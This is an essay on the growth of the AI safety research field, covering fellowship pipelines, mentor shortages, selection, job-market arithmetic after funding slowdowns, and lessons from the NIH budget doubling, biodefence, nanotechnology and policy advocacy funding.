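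MATS alone could support growth of perhaps 2% to 22% in the first year and about half that or less in the long run. The technical side of the field also gets people from other fellowships, doctoral programmes and direct hiring, so it can grow faster than this. But most of these sources also need experienced supervisors, often the same ones. For example, SPAR's spring 2026 mentors came from organisations including Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and MATS.

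The 80% figure can't hold for all fellowships. If the field had 1,100 people, grew by 40% in a year and replaced the 10% who left, it would hire 550 people. Even if all of them came from fellowships, they would be only 22 to 28% of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026. Either the field is growing much faster than this, or most fellows don't get a job in it within the year. Double counting explains some of the gap, since people often do one fellowship after another.

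### Which researchers teams lack

In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews for MATS with senior researchers, leaders and funders. Their report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, divides researchers into three types. "Connectors" come up with research directions, "iterators" run experiments and develop existing ideas, and "amplifiers" manage and support other researchers.

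| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The change between the second and third rows fits what happened at Redwood Research, which grew past ten people before it had enough managers. It also suggests that demand for managers will rise as recently funded organisations expand. About 18 months later, Kidd told the Into AI Safety podcast that training more amplifiers was the easiest way to help the field grow.

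In the interviews in late 2025, technical teams still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems take over routine experiments. The main shortage was of senior people who could supervise. Without them, organisations hired only people who could already work alone, which left capable juniors with nowhere to learn. Interviewees also said that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it.

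Kairos and Constellation spoke to about 30 leaders over the six months up to spring 2026 and concluded that the field now has a greater shortage of generalists (people who run operations, programmes and new projects) than of researchers. They were announcing a residency for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to emphasise this shortage. But MATS, which trains researchers, also reported high demand for people who manage and support them. This makes the conclusion more credible.

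A growing number of the experienced outsiders who could ease the shortage of mentors are trying to enter the field. Of the 25 interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 18 were with established professionals who were making serious efforts to move into AI safety.

All these studies rely on interviews. None counted how long jobs stayed vacant or how many searches failed, so they can identify shortages but not measure them. The preference for iterators in the first report may partly have been a preference for people who are easy to supervise.

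### Larger cohorts or stricter selection

A programme with 18 applicants for every place could take more people or choose more carefully. Choosing more carefully helps only if applications predict who will do well, and MATS has unusually good evidence on whether they do.

MATS's applicant scores predict fairly well whom mentors will pick. According to MATS (2026), an applicant ranked by a mentor had a higher score than one no mentor ranked about 82% of the time. Among applicants who reached the last stage, this fell to 68%. Mentors' later ratings of participants were harder to predict. Information from applications explained 8% of the variation in these ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. Scores on a standard coding test strongly predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings.

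These results make selection look slightly worse than it is. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and a test can appear useless within that group because it has already removed the weakest candidates. The ratings are also imperfect because mentors tended to score a fellow high or low on everything at once. Still, MATS has little reason to think more elaborate scoring would find much better fellows near the cutoff. A senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues had similar trouble identifying the best. Of the two who turned out strongest, he had first rated one only somewhat above average and the other below average.

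The case for strict selection is stronger if a few people do most of the valuable work. A commenter on MATS's review of its summer 2023 cohort thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of the impact. Someone at ML4Good wrote that its bootcamps of about 15 people are mostly for the best three, and that nobody from the bottom tenth of those admitted had ever turned out to be in the top tenth. A programme loses little by staying small if it can identify the best people when they apply, but if it can't, each extra place gives it another chance of finding one.

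The main drawback of a larger cohort is that mentors have less time for each fellow. In the early MATS cohort mentioned above, 61% of fellows said that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. Suppose MATS had admitted everyone on its summer 2026 waiting list, making 189 fellows instead of 126, with the same mentors. Long-run growth depends on the number of fellows per mentor multiplied by the chance that each fellow stays and later becomes a mentor. The number of fellows per mentor would rise by half, so growth would slow only if the average chance fell by more than a third. If none of the extra fellows succeeded but the original 126 did as well as before, the average chance would fall by exactly a third. The larger cohort could therefore slow growth only if the original 126 did worse because their mentors had less time for them.

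With 189 fellows, each mentor would have 1.9 fellows on average, well below the 3.2 of winter 2023–24. This suggests MATS could take most of its waiting list without overloading its mentors, if they are willing. MATS's steady ratings don't prove this, because the number of fellows with ratings hardly changed over those four cohorts, from 95 to 93. The summer 2026 cohort is the first real test of a larger programme, and its mentors' ratings will be more useful if MATS also tracks the people it put on the waiting list.

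Some employers suggested selecting researchers through a four-week work trial, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates as a normal fellowship. The trial would produce less research, and four weeks is a short time to judge whether someone can work alone. Other interviewees thought even three months was often too short. A programme could combine the two by starting with a larger group and offering a long extension only to those who do well. Mentors would then spend most of their time on people whose work they had already seen.

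## Whether trained researchers find lasting jobs

A fellow who finishes a training programme needs an employer who can pay a salary for years. Funders can double the number of trainees quickly because stipends are small and temporary, but hardly any funder will promise a salary for a decade. Trainees also do useful work on current projects, so a laboratory with a new grant takes them on whether or not there will be jobs for them later.

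The surplus of trained researchers is hard to see while budgets rise, because growing laboratories hire many of the people who finish. It becomes visible when growth slows, and by then the next trainees have already started. In American biology, for example, a student who began a doctorate in 2002 would typically have looked for a permanent post in about 2010, after five or six years as a student and about three as a postdoc (a temporary research job for people with doctorates).

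### How slower growth cuts hiring

Hiring can fall sharply even if a field never shrinks. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, explain why with a model that economists have long applied to companies' spending on machinery. If K is the number of researchers, I the number who enter in a year and a the share who leave, then

K(this year) = I + (1 − a) × K(last year)

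Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers loses 10% of them a year and wants to grow to 1,500, adding the same number each year.

| | Growth over five years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers hired in the first year | 200 | 150 |
| Researchers hired in the last year of growth | 240 | 195 |
| Researchers hired each year afterwards | 150 | 150 |
| Fall in hiring when growth ends | 38% | 23% |

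In this example, the field grows to 1,500 people over five years and then stays that size. Even without any cuts, trainees who finish just after the expansion find 38% fewer openings than those who finished a year earlier.

Freeman and Van Reenen prefer the slower path, arguing that building five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. If disruption rises with the square of the yearly increase, as is commonly assumed, the ten-year expansion causes half as much disruption in total. It also provides less research, with about 12,750 researcher-years over the decade compared with 14,000. The model doesn't include any benefit from getting results early, so the case for the slower path is weaker when the work is urgent.

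### The doubling of the NIH budget

In 1998 a coalition in Congress wanted to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. The budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion by 2003, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. The Bush administration completed the doubling and then almost froze the budget, which grew by 3% in 2004, 2.2% in 2005 and not at all in the next two years. By 2007 it bought about 11% less research than at its peak.

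Universities had used the boom to build and hire. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that medical schools employed 48% more faculty with PhDs in 2004 than in 1993, and that growth then stopped. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that biomedical doctoral programmes admitted 23% more students over the five years. The number of postdocs also grew, and many of the additional ones came from abroad, so laboratories could expand without waiting for American universities to train more people.

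The most important NIH grant for a biologist's career is the R01, which pays for an independent laboratory. Universities often expect a scientist to win one and renew it before granting tenure, a permanent post. Freeman and Van Reenen reproduce yearly figures that show how the odds of getting R01s and similar grants changed.

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate, applicants never funded before | Success rate, previously funded applicants |
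|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,327 | 23% | 35% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 21% | 35% |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 15% | 24% |

While the NIH budget was doubling, awards grew almost as fast as applications. In the next three years applications grew by another 18% while awards fell by 19%. By 2006 the NIH had about twice its 1998 budget but was making fewer of these awards, partly because the average new award had grown from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006.

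Applications kept rising as the odds got worse because, Freeman and Van Reenen explain, a scientist who might lose a laboratory will submit a second proposal to improve the chance of winning one grant. Winners of new grants had submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The share who won with their original version fell from 51% to 28%, and rewriting could delay a project by perhaps a year. In a shorter article, *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they note that some unsuccessful applicants can be expected to give up and leave over a longer period.

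The average scientist receiving a first R01 grant from the NIH was 35 in 1970, 37 in the mid-1980s and almost 43 in 2005. The age had been rising for decades before the NIH's budget doubled, as older scientists won more of the grants and younger ones worked in their laboratories, so the doubling didn't cause the trend. But the NIH missed the chance to reverse it while there was money to spare.

Hur and colleagues compared surveys of biomedical postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003. As the budget doubled, postdocs on average stayed longer in these temporary jobs and published about as much as before. American citizens stayed longer but didn't publish more. Foreigners with permanent residence published more, and their stays weren't significantly longer. The last survey was done in the final year of the doubling, so it can't include discoveries that took longer to make.

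### Dependence on trainees and soft money

*Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014), written by four senior biologists a decade after the doubling ended, blames the problem mostly on an old assumption that biomedicine would keep growing. One of the four, Harold Varmus, was NIH director when the doubling began. Graduate students and postdocs do most of the research, so a successful laboratory head trains far more scientists than the one needed as a replacement. A professor who trains a new PhD every two years for 30 years produces 15, and only one of them can inherit the post.

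Training many researchers works only if the number of posts grows very fast or most trainees are happy to do something else. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs got academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30% of postdocs in the 2000s to get academic research posts.

When a university charges a professor's salary to a government grant, the government also pays overheads on that salary, and the university can include the cost of borrowing for new buildings in its overhead claims. Alberts and colleagues argue that this rewarded universities for hiring more faculty without committing much of their own money. Thousands of professors then had to compete for grants to cover their own salaries as well as their research.

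Alberts and colleagues propose that the NIH pay graduate students through fellowships and training grants, whose numbers it can control, instead of through research grants. They would also raise postdocs' pay, limit how many years research grants can support a postdoc, and give more of the work to staff scientists, who are long-term employees rather than trainees. Staff scientists cost more, so a laboratory could employ fewer people on the same grant, but it would spend less time teaching beginners. They think some of these changes might take ten years.

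### Whether the growth or the stop did the damage

The doubling also has defenders, and a fair number of its critics think the NIH needs more money. *Doubling Down* (Sampat 2023) calls its effects mixed, but cites evidence that NIH funding made a late-stage contribution to about a quarter of important drugs and has indirect links to nearly all of them. This is good evidence for the value of medical research in general, but it doesn't isolate what the extra money achieved. Sampat attributes part of the trouble to the end of budget growth after 2003, and would prefer sustained increases to another rapid doubling.

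Freeman and Van Reenen say most scientists also believe the doubling sped up discovery, but the two economists found no clear sign of this in the number of papers. American biomedical publications kept growing at about the same rate after 1999. The economists concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the money, and counting papers doesn't show whether they got better.

Across both groups in the table, the success rate fell from 30% in 2003 to 21% in 2006. If the NIH had made as many awards in 2006 as in 2003, the rate would still have fallen to about 25%, so roughly half of the decline came from fewer awards and half from more applications. Some of the additional applications were a response to the cuts, which makes the stop responsible for somewhat more than half of the decline. But the number of individual applicants also rose by 15%, and many of them had presumably entered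 or expanded their laboratories during the boom. Competition for grants would therefore have increased even if funding had slowed gradually.

Success rates kept falling, to about 15% by the mid-2010s. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* attributes this partly to the growing number of investigators and partly to the NIH's decision to shift money from outside researchers' grants to contracts and its own laboratories.

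### The job market in AI safety

AI safety funding is still rising, so such a surplus would be hard to see now, but it could appear quickly if growth slowed. Under the earlier assumptions, the field hires about 550 people in a year of 40% growth. If growth then slows to 10%, it hires 308 the next year, 44% fewer, even though it has more staff than ever. If growth stops altogether, it hires 154. Fellowships expect to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and they would already have chosen many of the people competing for those jobs.

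Competition for advertised jobs already looks fierce. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a post about the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nick (2026) describes job advertisements that seem to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. This is one jobseeker's impression, but it is consistent with Coefficient Giving's round, which had more than 1,500 applications. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* thought applicants might collectively spend thousands of hours applying for a single job.

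However, applications per post exaggerate the surplus because people apply for many jobs. If 500 people compete for 100 posts and each applies for 20, the average post gets 100 applicants, although there are only five people for each job. The manager of a job board that lists such roles also replied to Nick that many impressive applicants lack the specific skills or knowledge of the field that the jobs need.

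MATS found in its late-2025 interviews that employers can be short of senior staff while turning away juniors. A laboratory with one overworked research lead gains little from hiring a tenth promising graduate. A grant that lets a senior researcher hand over administrative work might fix the shortage, but funding more junior salaries would not.

How long a job lasts usually depends on the length of the grant that funds it. Redwood Research's new grant lasts two years and Epoch AI's three, while the smallest Project Tailwind grants last 9 to 18 months. An employee of a new group may therefore have to start looking for another job within months of joining, in case the grant isn't renewed. Other researchers have no employer. A third of MATS's spring 2024 extension fellows were doing independent research afterwards, which usually means living on a small grant.

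Pay is less of a deterrent in AI safety than in biology. MATS's stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, plus housing and meals, and Redwood's critics say its research engineers earn far more. These are only two examples, however. Someone who gathered the published material on AI safety hiring in April 2026 found large gaps and often had only outdated or unreliable sources.

### When AI companies hire safety researchers

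A nonprofit that spends two years training a researcher and then loses her to an AI company has paid to train the company's new employee. But the prospect of a well-paid company job may be why she trained in the first place. Biomedical researchers could also go into industry. *Careers of an elite cohort* reports that among an elite group of American postdocs who started between 1992 and 1994, more ended up in industry than in tenured research posts. Without those industry jobs, even more people would have competed for academic posts.

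The mentor model gave long-run growth of about 10% a year. If company hiring raised the share of people who leave independent work each year from 10% to 15%, keeping that growth rate would require the number of trainees per mentor, the share who stay or the share who become mentors to rise by about half. To offset the departures, company salaries would have to attract a great many better recruits.

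Researchers who move from nonprofits to companies don't always stop mentoring. Google DeepMind staff supervise projects at SPAR, for example, so the training system may keep a mentor whom the nonprofit has lost. These moves probably do the most harm when a small group loses its research lead, and the least when a company hires a fellow no nonprofit had room for. More than 40% of the first Anthropic Fellows joined Anthropic, and nobody has shown how many of them had an offer elsewhere. Independent groups clearly lose a researcher who can publish criticism of that company without its permission.

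Research training can also be useful for jobs in government. A long-running American fellowship places scientists in federal offices for a year, and Alberts and colleagues report that about half of its fellows have stayed in policy work. Biosecurity and nuclear security need such people, and a former researcher in a ministry may understand outside advice better than a career official would.

### Too few posts in China and nuclear policy

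China has plenty of capable people but very few independent jobs for them in AI safety. A writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, met ambitious people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time. China has no established path into the work beyond an underfunded PhD track and a handful of positions, and graduates who care about AI risk are still expected to get a "real" job eventually.

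ChinaTalk attributes this mainly to funding and the rules on donations. China's 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and most donations go to uncontroversial causes such as health and education. Another law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public-security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90% of their money from abroad to getting the same share at home. A Western donor therefore can't create many independent posts in China simply by offering to pay for them.

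State institutions do some of the AI safety research in China. Shanghai AI Lab has a safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also builds AI models. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere began in 2025 as a network of people who already had jobs at universities and state bodies. A young researcher can join such an institution, but has less freedom than an independent researcher to spend years on a question that officials don't yet consider important. More training would do little for independent research in China, because most of the trainees would still have to find other work.

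Nuclear policy once had a career path of this kind, but parts of it have decayed. In *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field*, Manning (2026), a fellow at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that disarmament organisations are generally not hiring much and that some teams have only one or two people under 27. He suggests more social events, partly because money for new salaries is so hard to find. He worries that the field will eventually lack a whole generation of experts.

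Survey evidence gives his account some support. In early 2021, 231 people answered a survey for Gender Champions in Nuclear Policy, a network of the field's leaders. *Gendered Impacts of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Nuclear Workforce* (Brosnan, 2021) reports that 36% of early-career respondents, 36% of mid-career respondents and 26% of late-career respondents had considered leaving the field or changing career. More than 80% of respondents had at least ten years' experience, so the early-career figure comes from at most about 40 people. Those who considered leaving during the pandemic may also not have resigned.

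But the trouble started before the pandemic. Mackenzie Cater, who worked on the survey, said in The National Interest's *Tested by Crisis* that nuclear policy already had difficulty keeping early- and mid-career staff. Interviewees for an earlier study, N Square's *Greater Than*, complained about haphazard career paths and unpaid internships. In December 2021, two-thirds of the 158 respondents to another survey named dwindling funding as the field's most critical challenge, according to Ploughshares Fund's *Evolving the Field* (2022). Nearly half of them were senior leaders, who are responsible for raising the money.

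### What carries over from the NIH

The hiring arithmetic applies to any field that grows quickly on temporary money. Funders in such fields are also tempted to support trainees, because a programme can report 120 new fellows within months, while a grant for a permanent supervisor adds only one person. Dependence on temporary money is worse in independent nonprofits, which have no tenured posts.

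The delay would be shorter in most of AI safety. Its fellowships last months, so a surplus of trainees would appear within a year or two of a slowdown, and those who didn't find jobs would have lost less time than a biologist who spent a decade preparing. Many could also return to software jobs, a better fallback than most nuclear-policy specialists have. AI safety also relies less on trainees to do its research. MATS had only 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026, while a biology laboratory may depend on its students and postdocs for most of its experiments.

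Private donors can plan better than the NIH could. Congress sets the NIH's budget each year, and the agency can't save unspent money for the next. A foundation can save money in good years and promise five years of support, but it can also withdraw from a field without anyone's permission.

Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small payment to every grant, which universities would save to support researchers when funding levels off. A 2% payment on $1.6 billion of AI safety grants would raise $32 million a year. If each researcher costs $250,000 a year, that would pay about 250 people for six months. That could cover an ordinary gap between grants, but not the loss of a funder that provides three-quarters of the field's money.

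## How new money changes what researchers study

Researchers who live on expiring grants have to keep proposing work that somebody will fund. A large new funder therefore changes what people study as well as how many people study it. Some scientists move in from neighbouring fields and start something new. Others describe their existing work in the newly funded field's terms without changing it much. Applicants already in the field copy what funders have liked before. All three responses increase the number of grants and papers on the topic, so those counts are a poor measure of how much new research the money bought.

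### The price of a change of topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated what it takes to move a scientist to a different topic. Scientists can send the NIH almost any proposal, but the agency also publishes requests for applications, which set money aside for topics it wants studied. Myers compared the text of these requests with scientists' earlier work to measure how far each scientist would have to move to apply, then looked at who did.

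Scientists are more likely to apply when a request for applications offers more money, and less likely when its topic is further from their own. Comparing these two effects gives an estimate of how much money it takes to move scientists away from their usual work. Myers found that even a small change takes a substantial amount of expected funding.

Most applicants are rejected, so a laboratory deciding whether to enter a new area has to consider its expected funding, which is the value of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a laboratory must spend $200,000 of staff time on first results before it can write a convincing proposal, and then has a one in five chance of winning. The grant must be worth at least $1 million to the laboratory to justify the attempt. A funder that rejects most applicants therefore has to offer more to attract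 newcomers.

Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. His results therefore don't count against paying scientists to switch topics, though they suggest that few established scientists will do so for a small grant.

Moving someone into AI safety may cost less than moving the biomedical researchers Myers studied, who often have equipment, staff and years of samples tied to one subject. A mathematician needs no special equipment and can change topic with a semester's leave. A student who hasn't yet chosen a speciality has even less to give up, and MATS, which offers a $15,000 stipend, attracts far more applicants than it can take.

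When switching topics is hard, researchers are more tempted to relabel their existing work, which takes only an afternoon of rewriting. Suppose a field produces 100 papers a year and new grants pay for another 100. If 40 of the new papers would have appeared anyway under a different label, the field appears to have doubled but has added only 60 papers' worth of work. A funder can check for this by comparing a proposal with the applicant's publications from the previous three years, and by asking what the applicant would do without the grant. Both checks take time, and grantmakers have less of it when their budgets rise.

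Some relabelled work is still worth funding. A software security specialist may already know how to protect an AI model from theft, and a grant may help her finish her work sooner. But the funder should then count the grant as speeding up her work, not as adding a new researcher.

### American biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The government responded by expanding biodefence research. The biodefence budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of the NIH responsible for most of this research, rose from well under $100 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003.

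In March 2005 more than 700 microbiologists, led by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, published an open letter in *Science* to NIH director Elias Zerhouni. They argued that the agency was drawing people and money away from bacteria that matter more to public health. As evidence, they compared the number of grants before and after the attacks. The last column below adjusts for the second period being 11 months shorter, which the letter's percentages didn't do.

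| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six diseases linked to bioweapons, including anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 18 times as many |
| Model microbes unrelated to biodefence | 490 | 289 | Down 41% | Down 28% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | Down 27% | Down 11% |

The adjustment makes the rise in biodefence look even steeper, but the fall in research on other disease-causing microbes becomes fairly small.

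Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who ran the infectious-disease institute, replied jointly that the biodefence money had been added to the NIH's budget, not taken from basic microbiology. They also said that studying these agents would help researchers understand other infections.

This addresses the complaint about money better than the complaint about people. If biodefence drew its researchers from the rest of microbiology, other subjects could lose people without losing any of their budget. The counts can't show how often this happened, because a laboratory that had always studied a harmless relative of the plague bacterium could add plague to its next proposal and be counted in the first row with little change to its research.

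The money also paid for high-containment laboratories, where researchers study dangerous microbes. The airflow, sealed rooms and procedures in these laboratories are meant to keep infections inside. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the number of laboratories at the second-highest safety level registered to handle the most tightly regulated agents had grown from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. These figures left out laboratories that didn't need to register. No federal agency knew the total number, and none was responsible for working out how many the country needed or how much risk they created in total.

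In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning equipment used to expose animals to the microbe. The law required the university to report the infection, but it didn't. After an outside watchdog group uncovered the infection, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the university's research on such microbes in 2007.

The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. But if the FBI was right, giving many more people access to dangerous microbes carries a risk of deliberate attacks as well as accidents. A funder that regrets backing a fashionable topic in another field can stop paying for it, but a university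 with a new containment laboratory has a reason to keep looking for ways to use it.

### How nanotechnology's first advocates lost the name

Eric Drexler popularized the term "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it to mean machines that would build objects by placing molecules precisely. Such machines could make almost anything cheaply, but he warned that they might be catastrophic if people lost control of them. This version of the idea is now usually called molecular nanotechnology.

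In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which defined nanotechnology much more broadly, as research on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across that had useful properties because of their size. Chemists and materials scientists who worked on catalysts, coatings or computer chips could qualify even if they had no interest in Drexler's machines. Federal spending under the label rose from about $270 million in 2000 to more than $1.5 billion a year by the end of the decade. That money paid for some new work, but also for projects that would have had another name ten years earlier.

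The newcomers had good reasons to keep their distance from Drexler. Many thought his machines were impossible, and stories of runaway devices could frighten the public away from ordinary materials research. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers. They debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 without reaching agreement.

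That month President Bush signed a law authorising more nanotechnology research. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final law instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a more conventional branch of chemistry in which molecules arrange themselves. Drexler's supporters had helped create the public excitement that made the money possible, but had little say over who got it.

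Muehlhauser thinks conflict with chemists plausibly slowed the growth of molecular nanotechnology, and that conflict with cryobiologists did the same to cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Advocates in both fields focused on popular outreach before doing much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields, who came to feel the same way about them. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology, whose members study how cold affects living tissue, changed its bylaws to exclude people who practised or promoted cryonics.

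Being more polite to established researchers might not have been enough to win their support. A chemist who thinks a machine is physically impossible has a reason to object however polite its inventor is, and cryobiologists had good reason to doubt that anyone could revive a frozen body. But an advocate who has spent years calling researchers in neighbouring fields unimaginative is in a weak position when a government asks those researchers how to spend a billion dollars. Bioethicists had an easier time because American doctors' organisations had mostly neglected their subject.

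AI safety researchers could also lose control of what "AI safety" means. Their field depends on the much larger field of machine learning for recruits, reviewers and methods, and some of its early advocates wrote for the public long before there was much technical work to show. They are in a better position than Drexler's supporters were, because they now publish experiments that machine-learning specialists can check. But when governments begin funding the field on a large scale, the specialists who advise on that funding will have their own ideas about what "AI safety" should include.

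### Who chooses the topics in AI safety

The term "AI safety" already covers a wide range of research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) lists the new programme's priorities, which include ethics, robustness and privacy-preserving methods as well as the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. A privacy researcher could plausibly apply with a project she had already planned. It might be a good project, but counting her as an additional researcher on catastrophic risks would overstate the field's growth, as in the nanotechnology case.

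For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors publicly listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and tagged each with its research themes, to find out what the field as a whole is training people to do. Garg had already been reading such lists one by one to apply for research jobs, and sees each project as a bet by a senior researcher. Applicants who read the lists this way learn which subjects are likely to get them a place, so the mentors' choices influence people they never meet.

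However, a list of themes shows what mentors offer but not why they offer it. One of the 137 projects that SPAR listed for spring 2026 came from Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted to find signs of deception inside a model and use them to stop harmful actions, starting from behaviour described in Anthropic's research. The project was tagged as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Counting every tag gives a different breakdown of themes from assigning each project only one. Neither method would show whether the project was a change of direction for its supervisors. To find that out, an analyst would have to compare it with their earlier papers.

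Interpretability is also the best example of how quickly funding can concentrate on one method. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the boom and the disappointment. Researchers had hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one concept, but soon learned that this was wrong. In 2023 they had more success matching concepts to combinations of neurons, called features, including one in a small model that seemed to represent God. This work then attracted tens of millions of dollars.

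By 2024 and 2025 the method looked much weaker. Techniques that worked on very small models failed on real ones, and different teams produced different maps of the same model. The God feature responded to many kinds of vaguely religious text, and sometimes to text with no obvious connection to religion. When researchers tried using the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did at least as well. Researchers then returned to trying a wider range of techniques.

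Not all of that money was wasted. Some of the copying was replication, which revealed that two teams' maps disagreed. Researchers also changed course quickly, within about two years. The main loss was in training, because a fellow who learned only the favoured method in 2023 had to learn another in 2025, and the time a mentor had spent teaching the first was lost.

Programmes run by AI companies influence research topics more directly. Anthropic sets the priorities for its fellows. It says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. OpenAI prefers "empirically grounded" work and has its staff mentor fellows. It expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, between 14 September 2026 and 5 February 2027.

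In less than five months, a researcher can build a test that today's models fail, but can rarely develop a theory of why they fail, or discover that the question was a bad one and start again. A junior researcher who needs a publication to get the next job would be unwise to attempt a theory in that time. By one rough estimate, more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do experiments instead of theory, and fellowships also mostly train people for experiments.

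Whether this is a problem depends on why experiments are so common. They may be the most useful work available, since researchers can now test ideas on powerful models that didn't exist a few years ago. They are also easier for a newcomer to finish and for a mentor to check. The company programmes alone can't explain the pattern, because the 200 Anthropic fellows are spread over nearly two years, while the whole field expects at least 2,000 fellows in 2026. Longer projects can also get funding. Redwood Research has its two-year grant, and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute exists to work on theory. But these grants went to people with established reputations, and a newcomer with an ambitious idea has fewer sources of funding.

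Funders could test fairly cheaply whether short deadlines keep researchers from ambitious work. They could offer some fellows two years of funding without requiring a paper in the first, choose them from the same applicants as the ordinary fellows, and compare what the two groups propose. If the proposals are similar, short deadlines probably aren't the obstacle.

### Too much money for too few policy groups

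When donors to policy work copy one another, a few organisations can end up speaking publicly for the whole field. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that this has begun to happen in Washington. Few AI safety advocacy groups have experienced political staff, so new donors fund those few. These groups then gain contacts and a record of past campaigns, which help them raise more money.

Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce and strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development, which the industry has long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he connects to the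 Public First network of political committees, ran advertisements against Trahan.

Leicht thinks their strategy was reasonable. They expected a better bill later, and were allied with labour unions, child-safety groups and populists who would never have accepted the exchange. He is more worried about what other politicians learned. A member of Congress who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the main groups about something else may now decide that suggesting a compromise isn't worth the trouble.

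Leicht thinks adding money to the same few groups would make this worse. Narrow, visible spending gives opponents a target and makes the public suspicious, and he says some candidates have already stopped talking about AI because of high-profile industry spending. Donors who dislike the existing strategy may find nothing else to fund and give nothing. Leicht would rather they fund a wider range of organisations early, including ones that can work with both parties and with politicians who want different bargains.

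Leicht admits that he liked the bill and that it would probably have failed anyway, so its failure is weak evidence that concentrated money did any damage. The groups might have opposed it just as firmly with half the budget. Members of a movement with ten strategies may also spend their time fighting each other, and a politician may find it easier to deal with one group that can promise support. Still, Leicht's argument doesn't require the present strategy to be wrong. If one organisation receives most of the money and makes a mistake, donors have nobody else in place to try something different.

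The danger for policy researchers is that advocacy will determine which questions they study. A group that has publicly rejected any bill overriding state laws has little reason to pay for a careful study of which state laws would be worth giving up. An academic centre could do that study, but only if its donors aren't committed to the same campaign.

### Criticising the source of the money

Many of the new donors will owe their wealth to an AI company's success. Some of the groups they might support test that company's models, check its safety claims or argue for laws that would restrict it. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends that independent bodies review companies' claims and requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become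 a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

Donors can influence a field without threatening anyone, by funding some groups to grow faster than others. Suppose two groups each start with 20 staff. One recommends safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down, and donors fund it to grow by 40% a year. The other wants to halt training of the most advanced AI models and grows by 10% a year. After five years, the first has about 108 people and the second 32, so the first employs 77% of the combined staff, although nobody in either group has changed their mind or suppressed a result.

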